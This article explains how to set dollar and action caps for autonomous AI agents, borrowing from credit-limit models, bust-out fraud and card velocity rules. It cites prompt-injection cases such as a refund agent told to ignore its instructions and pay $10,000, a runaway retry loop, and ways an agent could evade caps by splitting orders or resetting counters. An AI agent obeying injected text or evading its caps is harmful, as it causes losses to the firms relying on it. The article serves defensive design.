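# How to set quantitative spending and action limits for autonomous AI agents

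## What spending and action limits are and what they bound

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that acts on other systems as well as writing text. It can place orders, pay invoices, issue refunds or delete files. A firm can give an agent a cap, which is the most it may spend or do before software stops it or passes the matter to a person. A purchasing agent, for example, reads requests from office staff, compares sellers, and buys supplies with a company card, mostly with nobody watching.

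Such an agent can lose a lot of money in one transaction. For example, it might misread a pack size and order forty pallets of paper instead of forty packs. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, mention an agent named Lobstar Wilde that tipped someone $450,000 in tokens instead of $100.

An agent can also lose money by repeating an action. For example, if a seller's website hangs after charging the card, the agent may find no confirmation and pay again. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), many of the models tested paid repeat charges. When a seller asked for a second payment for data already bought, the agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. Without a person in the loop, an agent can repeat an action very quickly. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an accounting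 agent at a financial-services provider that found a corrupted value in a ledger and kept trying to repair it. With no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 paid software calls in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000. The case comes from a report by the security firm Mandiant, which *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered.

An attacker can also take control of an agent. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, and the model follows them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a government security guidance document, gives the example of phishing emails that convince an email-monitoring agent to download malware. A supplier's invoice could carry instructions to the purchasing agent in the same way. The attacker has no reason to stop at one payment, so the loss tends towards the most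 the card allows. An injection attack on the agent AIxbt, which Marino and Juels also list, cost it $100,000 in cryptocurrency. A firm's exposure is the amount it can lose at the moment things go wrong, and for an agent without a cap that is the card's entire credit line.

### Kinds of limit

A per-action cap is a ceiling on the value of one payment or other action. It guards against a single mistaken order, and any cap below $450,000 would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's tip. But it doesn't limit the number of actions. With a $500 cap and no daily total, an agent that makes forty purchases an hour can spend $20,000 in an hour and $480,000 in a day. An agent can also get around the cap by splitting a large order into several small ones. The accounting agent's calls cost roughly $3 each, so no per-action cap that let it work would have helped. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 overruns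 from public reports about 21 software frameworks for agents, and describes retry loops that spend a few cents per attempt and reach thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The collection is evidence that overruns recur across unrelated projects, but it gives little indication of how common they are, because Khan searched specifically for them.

A velocity limit caps the number or total value of actions within a period, which limits the damage from repeated actions. It also limits a hijacked agent, but only within each period, because the allowance renews. A limit of $2,000 a day allows $6,000 over a three-day weekend if nobody checks until Tuesday. Without a per-action cap as well, a single bad order can use up the whole day's allowance.

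A third kind of limit covers a whole task, however long it takes. *Concordat* (2026), a software system for running agents, keeps a budget in dollars, tool calls and tokens (the text fragments model providers bill by), and a run stops once any limited amount reaches zero. If the agent hands part of the work to a second agent, the software takes the second agent's allowance out of the first one's, so the two cannot spend the same money. A task budget does not limit how many tasks the agent starts.

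Some actions, such as deleting records or sending messages, can cause harm that has no price when the agent acts. For these a firm needs an action limit, which caps something other than money. Action limits are easy to enforce; *Agent Contracts* (2026) lists steps, outside calls and elapsed time among the quantities that software can count and halt on. Choosing the unit is harder. Ten delete commands may remove ten rows or ten databases, so a limit on commands bounds the damage far less than a limit on rows does.

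Since each kind of limit has its own gap, designers combine them. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, checks the amount of each transaction and then the rolling totals for the day, week and month. The totals include payments that the agent has reserved but not yet made. The software checks the budget and reserves the money in one step, so that two simultaneous requests can't count on the same money. Otherwise, if $600 remained and two requests for $500 arrived together, both could pass. Khan reproduced this fault with several agents drawing on one budget. The faulty version exceeded its cap in 30 of 30 runs, while a counter that handled one request at a time exceeded it in none. *AESP* also lets a firm keep several spending policies active at once, but it approves a payment if any one of them permits it, so the loosest policy sets the real cap.

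Limits on amounts can't distinguish right purchases from wrong ones. A duplicate invoice for $90 passes all of them, so a firm has to compare receipts to catch it. A dollar cap also doesn't account for damage that never shows up as a payment. For example, the accounting agent also disrupted live business transactions while it looped.

### Average losses and rare ones

To decide whether a cap is worth its cost, a firm needs to estimate the loss the cap prevents. The simplest estimate is the expected loss, which is the chance of a bad event times the amount the firm would lose. A 2% chance each month of a mistaken $5,000 order gives an expected loss of $100 a month. Only money the firm can't recover counts as a loss. As Marino and Juels point out, firms can often reverse a payment made through the ordinary financial system but can't reverse one made on a blockchain, so the same mistaken order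 may cost much more on a blockchain.

An average hides the tail loss, the loss in rare, very bad cases. The two invented agents below have the same expected loss.

| Over 1,000 months | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Months with no loss | 500 | 995 |
| Months with a $200 loss | 500 | 0 |
| Months with a $20,000 loss | 0 | 5 |
| Expected loss per month | $100 | $100 |
| Value at risk, 99% level | $200 | $0 |
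| Expected shortfall, worst 1% of months | $200 | $10,000 |

Value at risk at the 99% level is the smallest amount that the loss does not exceed in at least 99% of months. Expected shortfall is the average loss in a stated worst share of cases, which in the table is the worst 1%. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) explains that value at risk gives the minimum loss in those worst cases, while expected shortfall gives the average. For a loss L and a level α such as 0.99, VaR(α) is the smallest ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ α, and ES(α) is 1/(1 − α) times the integral of VaR(u) from u = α to 1.

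Agent B loses nothing in 99.5% of months, so its value at risk is zero and it looks safer than Agent A. Its value at risk would still be zero if the rare loss were $200,000 instead of $20,000. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) reports a standard criticism, that value at risk ignores how severe losses are in the far tail. Expected shortfall accounts for that severity by averaging losses over the worst 1% of months. In 1,000 months, the worst ten include five that cost $20,000 and five that cost nothing, so Agent B's expected shortfall is $10,000.

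A common shortcut for that last calculation averages all losses at or above the value at risk. For Agent B that threshold is $0, so the shortcut includes every month and wrongly returns $100. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, compared the definitions in use and found that they can give different results when many outcomes have the same loss, as they do here. The integral form remains valid in such cases. This matters for agents in particular because a cap makes many different disasters end in the same loss.

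The joint value at risk of several agents can also exceed the sum of their individual values at risk, so a firm that approves each agent separately can underestimate its total risk. For example, if three copies of Agent B fail independently, each has a value at risk of $0, but the chance that all three get through a month without loss is only 98.5%, and their joint value at risk is $20,000. Their joint expected shortfall is about $20,150, which is less than the $30,000 sum of their individual expected shortfalls.

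Perrier (2025) gives a reason to think Agent B is a realistic worry. In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier argues that putting AI into a process can lower average errors while adding a small chance of catastrophic failure. In Perrier's mixture model, the process behaves like the older, well-measured one with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε the loss comes from a heavy-tailed distribution. Few firms have the data to estimate ε, so Perrier relies on expert judgment until data arrive. A trial period does not help much either, because Agent B has a 94% chance of going a full year without any loss.

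A cap is attractive here because it limits losses even if the firm doesn't know ε. If the firm limits Agent B to $5,000 a month in total, the worst month costs at most $5,000, whatever its probability. If the table's probabilities are right, the expected loss falls from $100 to $25 and the expected shortfall from $10,000 to $2,500. Agent A's losses do not change.

### What a lower cap costs

Those figures don't account for the legitimate purchases a cap would interrupt. Judged by them alone, a cap of $1,000 would be better still, and a cap of zero, which would stop the agent from buying anything, would be best. Some legitimate purchases will exceed any cap low enough to matter, and the firm must then either block them or have someone review them.

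A false decline is a legitimate action that gets blocked. *APEX* (2026), a system through which agents pay for access to online services, was tested in experiments that compared payments with and without a spending policy. The policy cut total spending by 27.3%, or $150, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded under it because it blocked those that exceeded the budget. The $150 includes any useful purchases the policy blocked, so it measures spending avoided rather than loss avoided.

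Blocking can also waste what the agent has already spent, because a task whose budget runs out nine-tenths of the way through may produce nothing useful. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes users who hit a usage limit mid-task and are left with an unfinished answer that they have paid for.

Escalation passes an action above the limit to a person for a decision instead of blocking it. In a worked example in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), a procurement agent needs human approval for any purchase above EUR 5,000. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, sketch a policy in which the user confirms purchases between $100 and $500 and the software blocks anything above $500. Both sets of figures are illustrations and may not suit a particular firm's agent.

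Review takes time and delays the work. Say the $5,000 monthly total sends ten legitimate purchases a month to a clerk, and each takes $10 of the clerk's time. Review then costs $100 a month and saves $75 on average. A firm that looks only at expected loss would drop the cap. A firm that could not easily absorb a $20,000 month would keep it and treat the extra $25 as something like an insurance premium. Every method of setting a limit involves a tradeoff between the loss a lower cap prevents and the work it blocks, delays or sends to a person.

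A static limit stays the same until someone changes it, while an adaptive limit rises or falls by rule as evidence about the agent or its losses comes in. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes a loop in which the audit record of past payments is used to update the agent's later limits. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen complain that agent budgets usually do not adjust as a project proceeds. Adaptive limits can give an agent more room when it performs well and less when it performs badly. However, Agent B appears safe in most years, so a rule that rewards clean months would keep raising its limit, and the rare loss would arrive when exposure was highest. Letting limits fall automatically but rise only with a person's consent would partly address this problem. *AESP* requires human authorization for any policy change that broadens what an agent may do.

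### Enforcement outside the model

The easiest way to limit an agent is to write the limit into its instructions, but this is unreliable even without an attacker. Across the 22 shopping-agent set-ups in *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), only 85% of outputs kept to the budget when the request stated a cap in words. Written limits are less reliable under attack, because the attacker's text reaches the model through the same channel as the firm's limit. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) gives the example of a customer who bought something for $149 and tells a refund agent to ignore its instructions and pay back $10,000. It calls a line in the prompt forbidding refunds above the order total a "soft constraint", which an injection can bypass.

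A hard limit is a check that an agent's request must pass before money is spent. In the design that Díaz and colleagues describe, a policy engine outside the model intercepts each request to act, compares it with fixed rules, and then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. The rules can also depend on context, such as whether the agent has recently processed untrusted data. Because the engine runs outside the model, an injection that takes over the model does not change the rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues more generally for moving enforcement from the untrusted model to a deterministic monitor. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* adds that hard constraints should be enforced as close to the wallet as possible. For the purchasing agent, that means the card issuer, which can decline a charge no matter which program sends it. The agent must also be unable to edit the rule. Digital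 NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) tells those responsible for an agent to set and lock its authority limits and to prevent the agent from changing them.

Khan found that the usual budget tools for model calls either detect the cost after the agent has committed to a call or reject the call once it is on its way. To refuse a call beforehand, software has to reserve an estimate of its price, and the default estimator in Khan's own tool reserved four to six times the actual cost. This problem affects metered services but not purchases with a quoted price.

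The code that enforces a limit can have bugs. An early version of *Concordat* accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by giving another agent a negative allowance. It also kept running after the dollar budget reached zero. The next version fixed both faults. Saboo and Dong's demonstration has a rule that is meant to limit refunds to the order's $149, but it only checks whether the command sent to the database contains the text "149.00". The rule blocks a refund of $10,000.00 but would allow one of $10,149.00, because that amount contains the text.

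## Credit card lines: setting and raising a limit by expected loss

Even when an agent can't edit its cap, someone still has to decide how high to set it. Card lenders have worked on a similar problem for decades. A credit limit, or line, caps how much a borrower may owe at one time, and lenders set it knowing that some borrowers will never repay.

Most card lenders begin with a credit score, a number that predicts how likely a person is to repay. The most common one in the United States, the FICO score, runs from 300 to 850. Each bank then applies its own policy, for example by sorting customers into score groups and giving each group a different limit (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2018, *Do Banks Pass Through Credit Expansions to Consumers Who Want to Borrow?*). So's doctoral thesis, *Optimizing credit limit policy by Markov Decision Process Models*, describes lenders who instead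 use a grid, with risk on one side and the customer's average balance (a stand-in for profit) on the other. According to the thesis, the limit in each cell is usually a subjective judgment.

### Expected loss on a line

A lender can check that judgment by estimating what a limit will cost in unpaid debt:

expected loss = probability of default × share lost × exposure at default

exposure at default = current balance + conversion factor × unused line

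The share lost is the fraction of the debt that the lender never recovers. The conversion factor is the fraction of the unused line that a borrower draws before defaulting. It matters because people in financial trouble borrow more on their cards, so today's balance understates what they will owe when they stop paying.

In So's data on 50,797 accounts at a British lender, among accounts with limits of £3,501 to £4,500, those with the best scores owed £282 on average, while those in default owed £3,047. Assuming a typical limit of £4,000, a borrower whose balance rose from £282 to £3,047 would have drawn about 74% of the unused line. For a borrower who started at £1,497, the balance for customers with weaker scores, the figure is 62%. Both percentages are rough because they compare different accounts instead of following the same ones over time.

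For example, a lender is considering raising a borrower's limit from $5,000 to $8,000. The borrower has a $2,000 balance and a 3% chance of default over the next year. The conversion factor is 50% and the share lost is 85%.

| | $5,000 line | $8,000 line |
|---|---|---|
| Current balance | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Unused line | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Exposure at default | $3,500 | $5,000 |
| Expected loss | $89.25 | $127.50 |

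The rise adds $38.25 to the expected loss, so the lender has to earn more than that from it over the year, after the cost of funding and running the account. Each extra dollar of limit adds 3% × 85% × 50%, or about 1.3 cents, to the expected loss. If the borrower would draw the whole line before defaulting, the added loss doubles to $76.50.

Lenders can rely on an average like this more safely than the owner of a single agent can, because one borrower's default is small next to the income from thousands of others. But defaults rise and fall together. The share of card debt written off in Hong Kong was 3.78% at the end of 2002, during a slump, and 0.68% at the end of 2007, according to So. A limit that is profitable at the 2007 rate may lose money at the 2002 rate.

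### When a higher limit causes more defaults

The calculation above uses the same 3% default rate for both lines, but a borrower with a higher limit can run up a debt that is harder to repay. Bierman and Hausman allowed for this in a 1970 model, which *Calculating optimal limits for transacting credit card customers* (2015) includes in a short history of the field. Their rule, as given by So, is that a borrower who repays a standard amount with probability p repays y times that amount with probability p^y.

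If the $5,000 line is the standard amount, p is 0.97. The $8,000 line is 1.6 times the standard, so the chance of repayment falls to 0.97^1.6, or about 0.952, and the default rate rises from 3% to about 4.8%. Expected loss on the larger line becomes about $202, and the increase in the line now has to earn about $113.

To see where the increase comes from, write PD(L) for the default rate at limit L, E(L) for the exposure and s for the share lost. Expected loss is s × PD(L) × E(L), and each extra dollar of limit adds

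s × [PD(L) × E′(L) + PD′(L) × E(L)].

The first term is the loss on the extra money a defaulter draws. The second is the loss from a higher chance of default, which applies to the entire debt, including the part the borrower could have run up under the old limit. In the example, the first term is $38 of the $113 and the second is $75.

Bierman and Hausman assumed their rule rather than measuring the effect of higher limits. That effect is hard to measure because lenders give high limits to people they expect to repay, so a simple comparison makes high limits look safe. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by studying jumps in limits at credit-score cutoffs. At one bank, people with a score of 714 received an average limit of about $2,900, while people with 715 received about $5,600. A one-point difference in score barely distinguishes borrowers, so any sharp difference in their later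 behavior comes from the limit. The researchers found 743 such jumps, averaging $1,472, at the eight largest US banks. Their data covered 8.5 million new cards within 50 points of a cutoff. They also checked that interest rates and borrowers' credit histories did not jump at the same scores.

| | Scores up to 660 | Scores above 740 |
|---|---|---|
| Average starting limit | $2,561 | $6,941 |
| Extra debt on the card after a year, per extra $1 of limit | 58 cents | 23 cents |
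| Extra debt across all the person's cards | 59 cents | about zero |
| Change in the chance of falling 90 days behind within four years, per extra $1,000 | +1.16 points, from 14.5% | about zero |
| Extra debt written off over four years, per extra $1 | 21.6 cents | 3.7 cents |
| Profit over four years on an extra $1 | 0.2 cents | −0.4 cents |
| Change in that profit if the limit rises by $1,000 | −6.8 cents | −0.4 cents |

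High-score customers mostly moved debt from other cards, and their limits had almost no effect on whether they paid. Low-score customers borrowed more in total and fell behind more often, but the effect was smaller than the 1970 rule implies. A $1,000 rise is a 39% increase for the low-score group, and p^y would predict about five more people in a hundred falling seriously behind. Agarwal and colleagues measured about one more in a hundred, with a 95% interval of 0.34 to 1.88.

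In the low-score group, the banks also lost more on an extra dollar of limit than on the average dollar. Over four years they wrote off about $403 per account, or roughly 18 cents per dollar of limit, compared with 21.6 cents for the extra dollar. Agarwal and colleagues give two possible reasons. More debt may itself cause default, and people who were going to default anyway may be more likely to take up extra credit, which economists call adverse selection. A lender that uses its average loss rate to estimate losses on a limit increase will therefore set low-score limits too high.

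In their model, a bank should raise a limit until the next dollar of credit earns no profit. Profits on the extra dollar were close to zero for both groups in the table, so these banks were near that point. The last row shows how much a mistake costs. If the profit on each extra dollar falls in a straight line, as the researchers assume, setting a low-score limit $1,000 too high loses about $32 per account over four years, and $2,000 too high loses about $132. The loss therefore grows faster than the overshoot. For high-score customers, the $1,000 error loses about $6, so accuracy matters most for the riskiest borrowers.

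*Consumption Response to Credit Expansions* (Aydin, 2022) reports a randomized experiment on credit limits. A large retail bank in Turkey had approved 45,307 customers for an automatic increase. It temporarily withheld the increase from a randomly selected subset, according to the trial's registration (Aydin, 2021). The average increase was $1,600, or 145% of average monthly income. Participants borrowed 11 cents per extra dollar of limit in the first quarter and 28 cents by the third year. Even people who had been far from their old limits borrowed more.

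That last result suggests that raising the limit also increases the current balance used in the formula. If the customer in the example borrows 28 cents for each dollar of the $3,000 rise, the balance grows to $2,840 and the exposure to $5,420. At the original 3% default rate, the rise then adds about $49 to the expected loss instead of $38.25. Aydin's participants had all passed the bank's screening, so riskier customers might borrow more.

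### Raising a limit month by month

A lender can also revise a limit as a borrower's record grows, which makes it an adaptive limit. A rise that looks profitable this month may leave the lender with a larger loss next year, so the lender has to think several steps ahead. One way to do that is a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choices under uncertainty. It has four parts:

- The state is what the lender knows about the account now, such as its limit and score.
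- The action is the limit the lender chooses.
- The reward is the profit or loss for the period.
- The transition is the set of probabilities for the account's next state.

The lender then computes, for every state, which action gives the highest total of present and expected future profit.

*Managing Credit Lines and Prices for Bank One Credit Cards* (Trench, Pederson and colleagues, 2003) describes such a system, built for an American card issuer. It used each account's history of purchases, payments, profit and late-payment risk to choose an interest rate and a credit line. In benchmark tests lasting more than a year, it outperformed the bank's existing method, and its developers estimated that it might add over $75 million to annual profits.

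So and Thomas (2011), in *Modelling the profitability of credit cards by Markov decision processes*, based the state on the behavioural score, which a lender updates from how a customer uses and repays the card. So's thesis sets out a full version. With l for the limit band and i for the score band, the value of an account over t months is

V_t(l, i) = max over l′ ≥ l of { r(l, i) + λ Σ p(i′ | l, i) V_{t−1}(l′, i′) },

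where the sum runs over the possible next score bands i′. Here r is this month's profit, p is the probability of moving to band i′ next month, and λ is a discount factor, such as 0.995, that makes later profits count for less. The condition l′ ≥ l means the lender can keep or raise a limit but not lower it, which So says is many lenders' policy.

In So's analysis, monthly profit is 2% of the balance and the loss on default is the whole balance. In the top limit band, for example, a customer in the weakest of four ordinary score groups earned the lender about £64 a month. That customer had a 0.19% chance of defaulting each month, and a default would cost £5,722, so the expected loss was about £11. A customer in a separate "risk" group earned the lender about £110 but had a 33% chance of defaulting within the month, which made the expected loss about £1,890.

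With numbers like these, the best policy in the model was to raise almost every account in the four ordinary groups to the top limit, including many with very small limits. But So warns against applying this policy directly, because many of those customers could not repay the larger debts. The low default rates in the top band come from customers the lender had already chosen for high limits, but the model assigns the same rates to a customer it moves there from a £400 limit. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing similar people on either side of a cutoff.

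One remedy So tried was to replace the observed default rates with cautious ones. In one limit band, the three best score groups had 166,052 monthly records and no defaults. If the true monthly default rate is q, the chance of seeing no defaults in n records is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives q of about 3/n, or 0.0018% here, which So used instead of zero for the best group. These adjustments lowered the accounts' estimated values by about 1% and left the recommended limits unchanged. Even the cautious rates were very low, and they still came from customers at their existing limits.

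The results from Bank One are better evidence that the approach can work, because the bank compared the system with its existing method over time, whereas So's policy came entirely from past records. Both depend heavily on the transition probabilities, which have to describe what a customer will do at the new limit.

### Bust-out fraud

In a bust-out, a borrower builds a good record to win a high limit, then draws all of it and disappears. The Federal Reserve's *Payment Default Scheme* describes fraudsters who open several accounts under a synthetic identity (an invented person) and pay every bill on time and in full. This clean history typically earns them a higher limit on each account. TransUnion's *How to prevent bust-out fraud* puts annual bank card losses from bust-outs at $1 billion, based on the credit bureau's own analysis.

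The person who uses a good credit record may not be the one who earned it. CU Times' *Latest card fraud scheme focuses on good credit histories* (2003) reports a Virginia case in which police and the FBI alleged that a ring took more than $5 million from banks and card companies. They said the ring paid people to open card accounts, bought the accounts from them, and then built up strong histories and higher limits before making fraudulent charges. Similarly, an attacker who hijacks an AI agent gets the limit that the agent's earlier conduct earned.

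Good conduct predicts a lower risk of ordinary default. In So's data, accounts in the risk group had an 18% to 33% chance of defaulting within a month, depending on their limit, while the chance never exceeded 0.3% in the four ordinary groups. This supports starting with a low limit, so that the lender risks little money while learning who struggles to pay, and then raising it for those who don't. A fixed low limit would lose the lender good business from most customers.

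But a lender can't detect a planned bust-out from a clean record, because the planner pays as reliably as anyone. Suppose 1 in 100 new customers is planning one, and 10% of the honest customers miss a payment in the first year. Planners then make up 1.1% of the customers with a clean year, slightly more than before. If the lender raises the limit on all the clean accounts from $2,000 to $10,000, its expected loss to planners rises from $20 to about $111 per account, assuming that they draw the full limit and repay none of it. American Banker's *Crafty criminals put new card scams in play* reports that real cases are hard to detect because the customer usually had a good record with the bank.

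Any limit that rises with good conduct has this weakness, and it also gives a dishonest borrower a reason to wait. Such a borrower gains from behaving well for another year whenever the next rise is worth more than it costs to earn. If a year of on-time payments costs $300 in interest and effort, a $4,000 rise is worth waiting for and a $200 rise is not. Raising the limit slowly therefore makes the scheme less profitable and gives the lender more time to notice something wrong, but it also delays rises for honest customers, who are the large majority.

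A hard maximum limits the loss even if the lender never identifies a borrower who is planning a bust-out. The lender can set the maximum at the amount it could tolerate losing if the borrower drew the full line tomorrow. This assumes a conversion factor of 100%, which is right for a borrower planning a bust-out; the average for ordinary defaulters is too low.

Lenders also look for evidence beyond the borrower's conduct on the account. According to Aydın's online appendix, the Turkish bank screened customers for automatic limit increases by estimating the effect on revenue and default risk, filtering out risky customers with its own scores, and checking credit bureau files for past delinquency. FICO's *Key Considerations to Manage Bust-Out Fraud and Check Kiting* recommends watching where payments come from, whether they bounce, how old the account is and whether spending suddenly jumps.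 These checks help because a bust-out often involves several lenders, each of which sees only its own account. They aren't conclusive, because a successful bust-out also deceives the credit bureaus, according to TransUnion.

### The records behind a lender's limit

A lender can estimate the terms of the formula because it has data on many similar borrowers. Agarwal and colleagues had monthly data on more than 400 million cards. So's sample was much smaller, but 50,797 accounts over four years still give more than two million monthly observations. International banking rules require lenders to keep such data for five years. Lenders also have a clear definition of failure, since US regulators generally require them to write off a card balance once it is 180 days overdue. They can see how a customer handles credit from other lenders through credit bureaus, and they run randomized trials to measure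 the effect of changing a limit.

The owner of an AI agent usually has little of this. A firm may have a few months of logs from one agent, and no bureau reports how the same agent behaved for other firms. A new model or changed instructions can make the old log a poor guide, as if a different person had taken over the card. Running more copies produces a longer log, but the copies may share the same faults, so they are not like separate borrowers. A single agent's log grows slowly. For example, So's cautious default rate of 0.0018% was based on 166,052 monthly records without a default. An agent that makes 200 purchases a month would need 69 years to produce that many records.

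## Card velocity rules: limits on count and value over time

A credit line limits how much a cardholder can owe, but not how fast. A thief who steals the number of a card with a $5,000 line can spend all of it in an afternoon. Card issuers therefore add velocity limits, often called velocity rules. Issuers also need less history to set these rules than to set a credit line, because they can rely largely on data from ordinary payments, which are plentiful, rather than from rare defaults.

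### What a rule contains

*Velocity Limit Rules*, a technical guide from Lithic, whose software runs card programs, describes the parts of a rule. The issuer sets a maximum number of payments, a maximum total value, or both, over a period between ten seconds and a year. The limits can apply to each card separately or to all the cards on an account together. The issuer can also restrict the rule to certain types of merchant, countries or ways of entering the card number. Lithic's example limits cash machine withdrawals to $400 a day per card.

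For a firm with several agents, it matters whether a limit applies to each card or to the whole account. If ten agents each have a card with a $500 daily limit, the firm can lose $5,000 in a day. A $500 daily limit on the whole account holds the total to $500, but one agent stuck in a loop could then spend it all and leave nothing for the other nine.

Merchants often count attempts by something other than the card, because a fraudster may try many stolen cards in a row. Adyen's *Standard risk rules*, a guide for shops that take payments through Adyen, describes limits on attempts per email address or IP address. Adyen can also link a shopper's payments across devices. It keeps a separate count for each merchant account, so attempts at two shops with the same owner aren't added together.

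Issuers and processors also respond to a breach differently. Highnote, another issuer, declines the payment, according to its guide *Configure Velocity Controls*. It also offers a cooldown that makes the cardholder wait a minute or an hour between payments. Adyen instead raises the payment's risk score, so one breach may not stop the payment. Some systems send the payment to a person for review.

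Lithic warns that its running totals can lag, so a card may occasionally exceed its limit. The lag matters little for a person paying at a till, but an agent could send dozens of payments before the total updates. Highnote's count returns to zero if someone detaches a rule from a card and reattaches it, so an agent that can edit its card's settings can reset its own count.

### Fixed windows, sliding windows and token buckets

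The simplest way to count is a fixed window. The software adds up payments from midnight to midnight, then restarts from zero. With a limit of $500 per calendar day, an agent can spend $500 at 11:58 p.m. and another $500 at 12:02 a.m., which is $1,000 in four minutes. The reset can also come during the day. Highnote's day ends at midnight UTC, which is 4 or 5 p.m. in San Francisco. Appwrite, a software company, also notes that programs blocked by the limit tend to retry all at once when the window resets.

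A sliding window removes the reset by adding up the previous 24 hours of spending at each payment. The agent that spent $500 at 11:58 p.m. can spend nothing more until 11:58 p.m. the next day. An exact version has to record the time and amount of every payment, which takes a lot of storage at high volumes.

In *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, Desgats describes how the internet company Cloudflare estimates the rate of web requests from only two counts, one for the current period and one for the previous period. Suppose the limit is 50 requests a minute, and a client made 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. Three-quarters of the previous minute still falls within the last 60 seconds, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, just under the limit. In an analysis of 400 million requests, this method wrongly allowed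 or blocked only 0.003% of them.

The estimate assumes that activity in the previous period was steady, which is risky for an agent that spends in bursts. If the agent spends its whole $500 at 11:55 p.m., by noon the next day the estimate counts only half of that and allows another $250, while an exact sliding window would allow nothing.

A token bucket works more like an allowance. The bucket holds at most b dollars and refills at r dollars an hour. Each payment takes its amount out of the bucket, and the software stops any payment larger than what is left. Over t hours the agent can spend at most

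b + rt.

The bucket starts with at most b and the refill adds at most rt over a time t, so the agent can spend at most b + rt in that time. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a computer-networking textbook, proves the same bound for data sent over a network. The bucket's size is also a per-action cap, because a payment larger than b can never pass.

The table compares the most an agent could spend under three rules, each of which someone might describe as "$500 a day".

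| Rule | Any 10 minutes | Any 24 hours | Any 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 per calendar day | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| $500 in any 24 hours | $500 | $500 | $1,500 |
| $200 bucket, refilled at $12.50 an hour | $202 | $500 | $1,100 |

The bucket has the lowest worst case, but it allows only $300 a day of steady spending. Desgats notes that the bucket's two settings can be hard to tune. A firm can combine two buckets, one to limit bursts and a larger, slower one to limit the long-run total. It can also delay an agent's payment until the bucket refills instead of refusing it, though such a delay would be impractical for a shopper in a queue.

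### Choosing the threshold from normal behavior

Adyen tells merchants to base their thresholds on how their good shoppers behave. A common way to do this is to set the limit at a high percentile of legitimate cardholders' daily spending. A limit at the 99th percentile interrupts legitimate cardholders on 1% of days. The issuer then has to check how much fraud the limit would stop.

Suppose an issuer has records of 100,000 legitimate card-days (one card's spending on one day) and 100 on which a thief had the card. The thief tried to spend $300 on 50 of those days, $1,000 on 30 and $3,000 on 20. Interrupting a legitimate card-day costs the issuer $15 in lost fees and goodwill. A thief spends up to the limit before the card stops working.

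| Daily limit | Percentile of good days | Good days interrupted | Cost of interruptions | Fraud prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 95th | 5,000 | $75,000 | $80,000 | $5,000 |
| $500 | 99th | 1,000 | $15,000 | $65,000 | $50,000 |
| $1,200 | 99.9th | 100 | $1,500 | $36,000 | $34,500 |

The $500 limit does best here. But if each interruption cost $50, the $1,200 limit would gain $31,000 and the $500 limit only $15,000. The percentile alone is not enough to choose a limit, because it doesn't measure fraud or costs.

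The best limit, $500, flags 50 fraudulent days and 1,000 good ones, so its precision, the share of flagged days that are fraudulent, is about 5%. Its recall, the share of fraudulent days that it flags, is 50%. An issuer could choose a limit by these measures instead of by cost. *On Finding Bi-objective Pareto-optimal Fraud Prevention Rule Sets for Fintech Applications* (2023) gives the example of seeking the highest recall with precision of at least 0.9. No limit in the table comes close to that precision, so a velocity rule usually needs to be combined with other evidence.

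Several rules together also interrupt more people than any one of them alone. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, found that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of clean traffic, would together send 47% of it to review. Srivastava and Paul so set the thresholds to keep the combined share near 10%.

### When to block a single payment

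The same comparison works for one payment. Let p be the chance that it is fraudulent, L the loss if a fraudulent payment goes through, and C the cost of a false decline. The issuer should block the payment when

p × L > (1 − p) × C.

If a $900 payment has a 2% chance of fraud and a false decline costs $15, approving the payment costs 0.02 × $900 = $18 on average, while blocking it costs 0.98 × $15 = $14.70, so the issuer should block it. A $500 payment with the same chance of fraud should go through, because approving it costs only $10 on average. The two expected costs are equal at $735, so this rule implies a per-action cap of $735 if every payment carries a 2% risk. If the risk were 0.1%, the cap would be about $15,000.

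*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a fuller example for a bank. Approving a fraudulent payment of x dollars loses x, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of x. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. The bank should therefore refuse a payment when p, the probability that it is fraudulent, is greater than (20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x).

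| Payment | Refuse if the chance of fraud exceeds |
|---|---|
| $10 | 40% |
| $100 | 15% |
| $1,000 | 3.8% |
| $5,000 | 2.3% |

The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment even if it is 95% likely to be legitimate. *Instance-dependent cost-sensitive learning for detecting transfer fraud* applies the same idea to bank transfers, with a separate threshold for each transfer.

The rule misses losses that build up through repetition if a firm applies it to each payment separately. If a false decline costs $15, blocking one of the runaway accounting agent's $3 calls is worthwhile only when the chance that something is wrong exceeds 83%. The firm can correct for this by setting L to the amount the agent could spend before anyone next checks on it, and a velocity limit keeps that amount down.

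### Evidence on false declines and rule tuning

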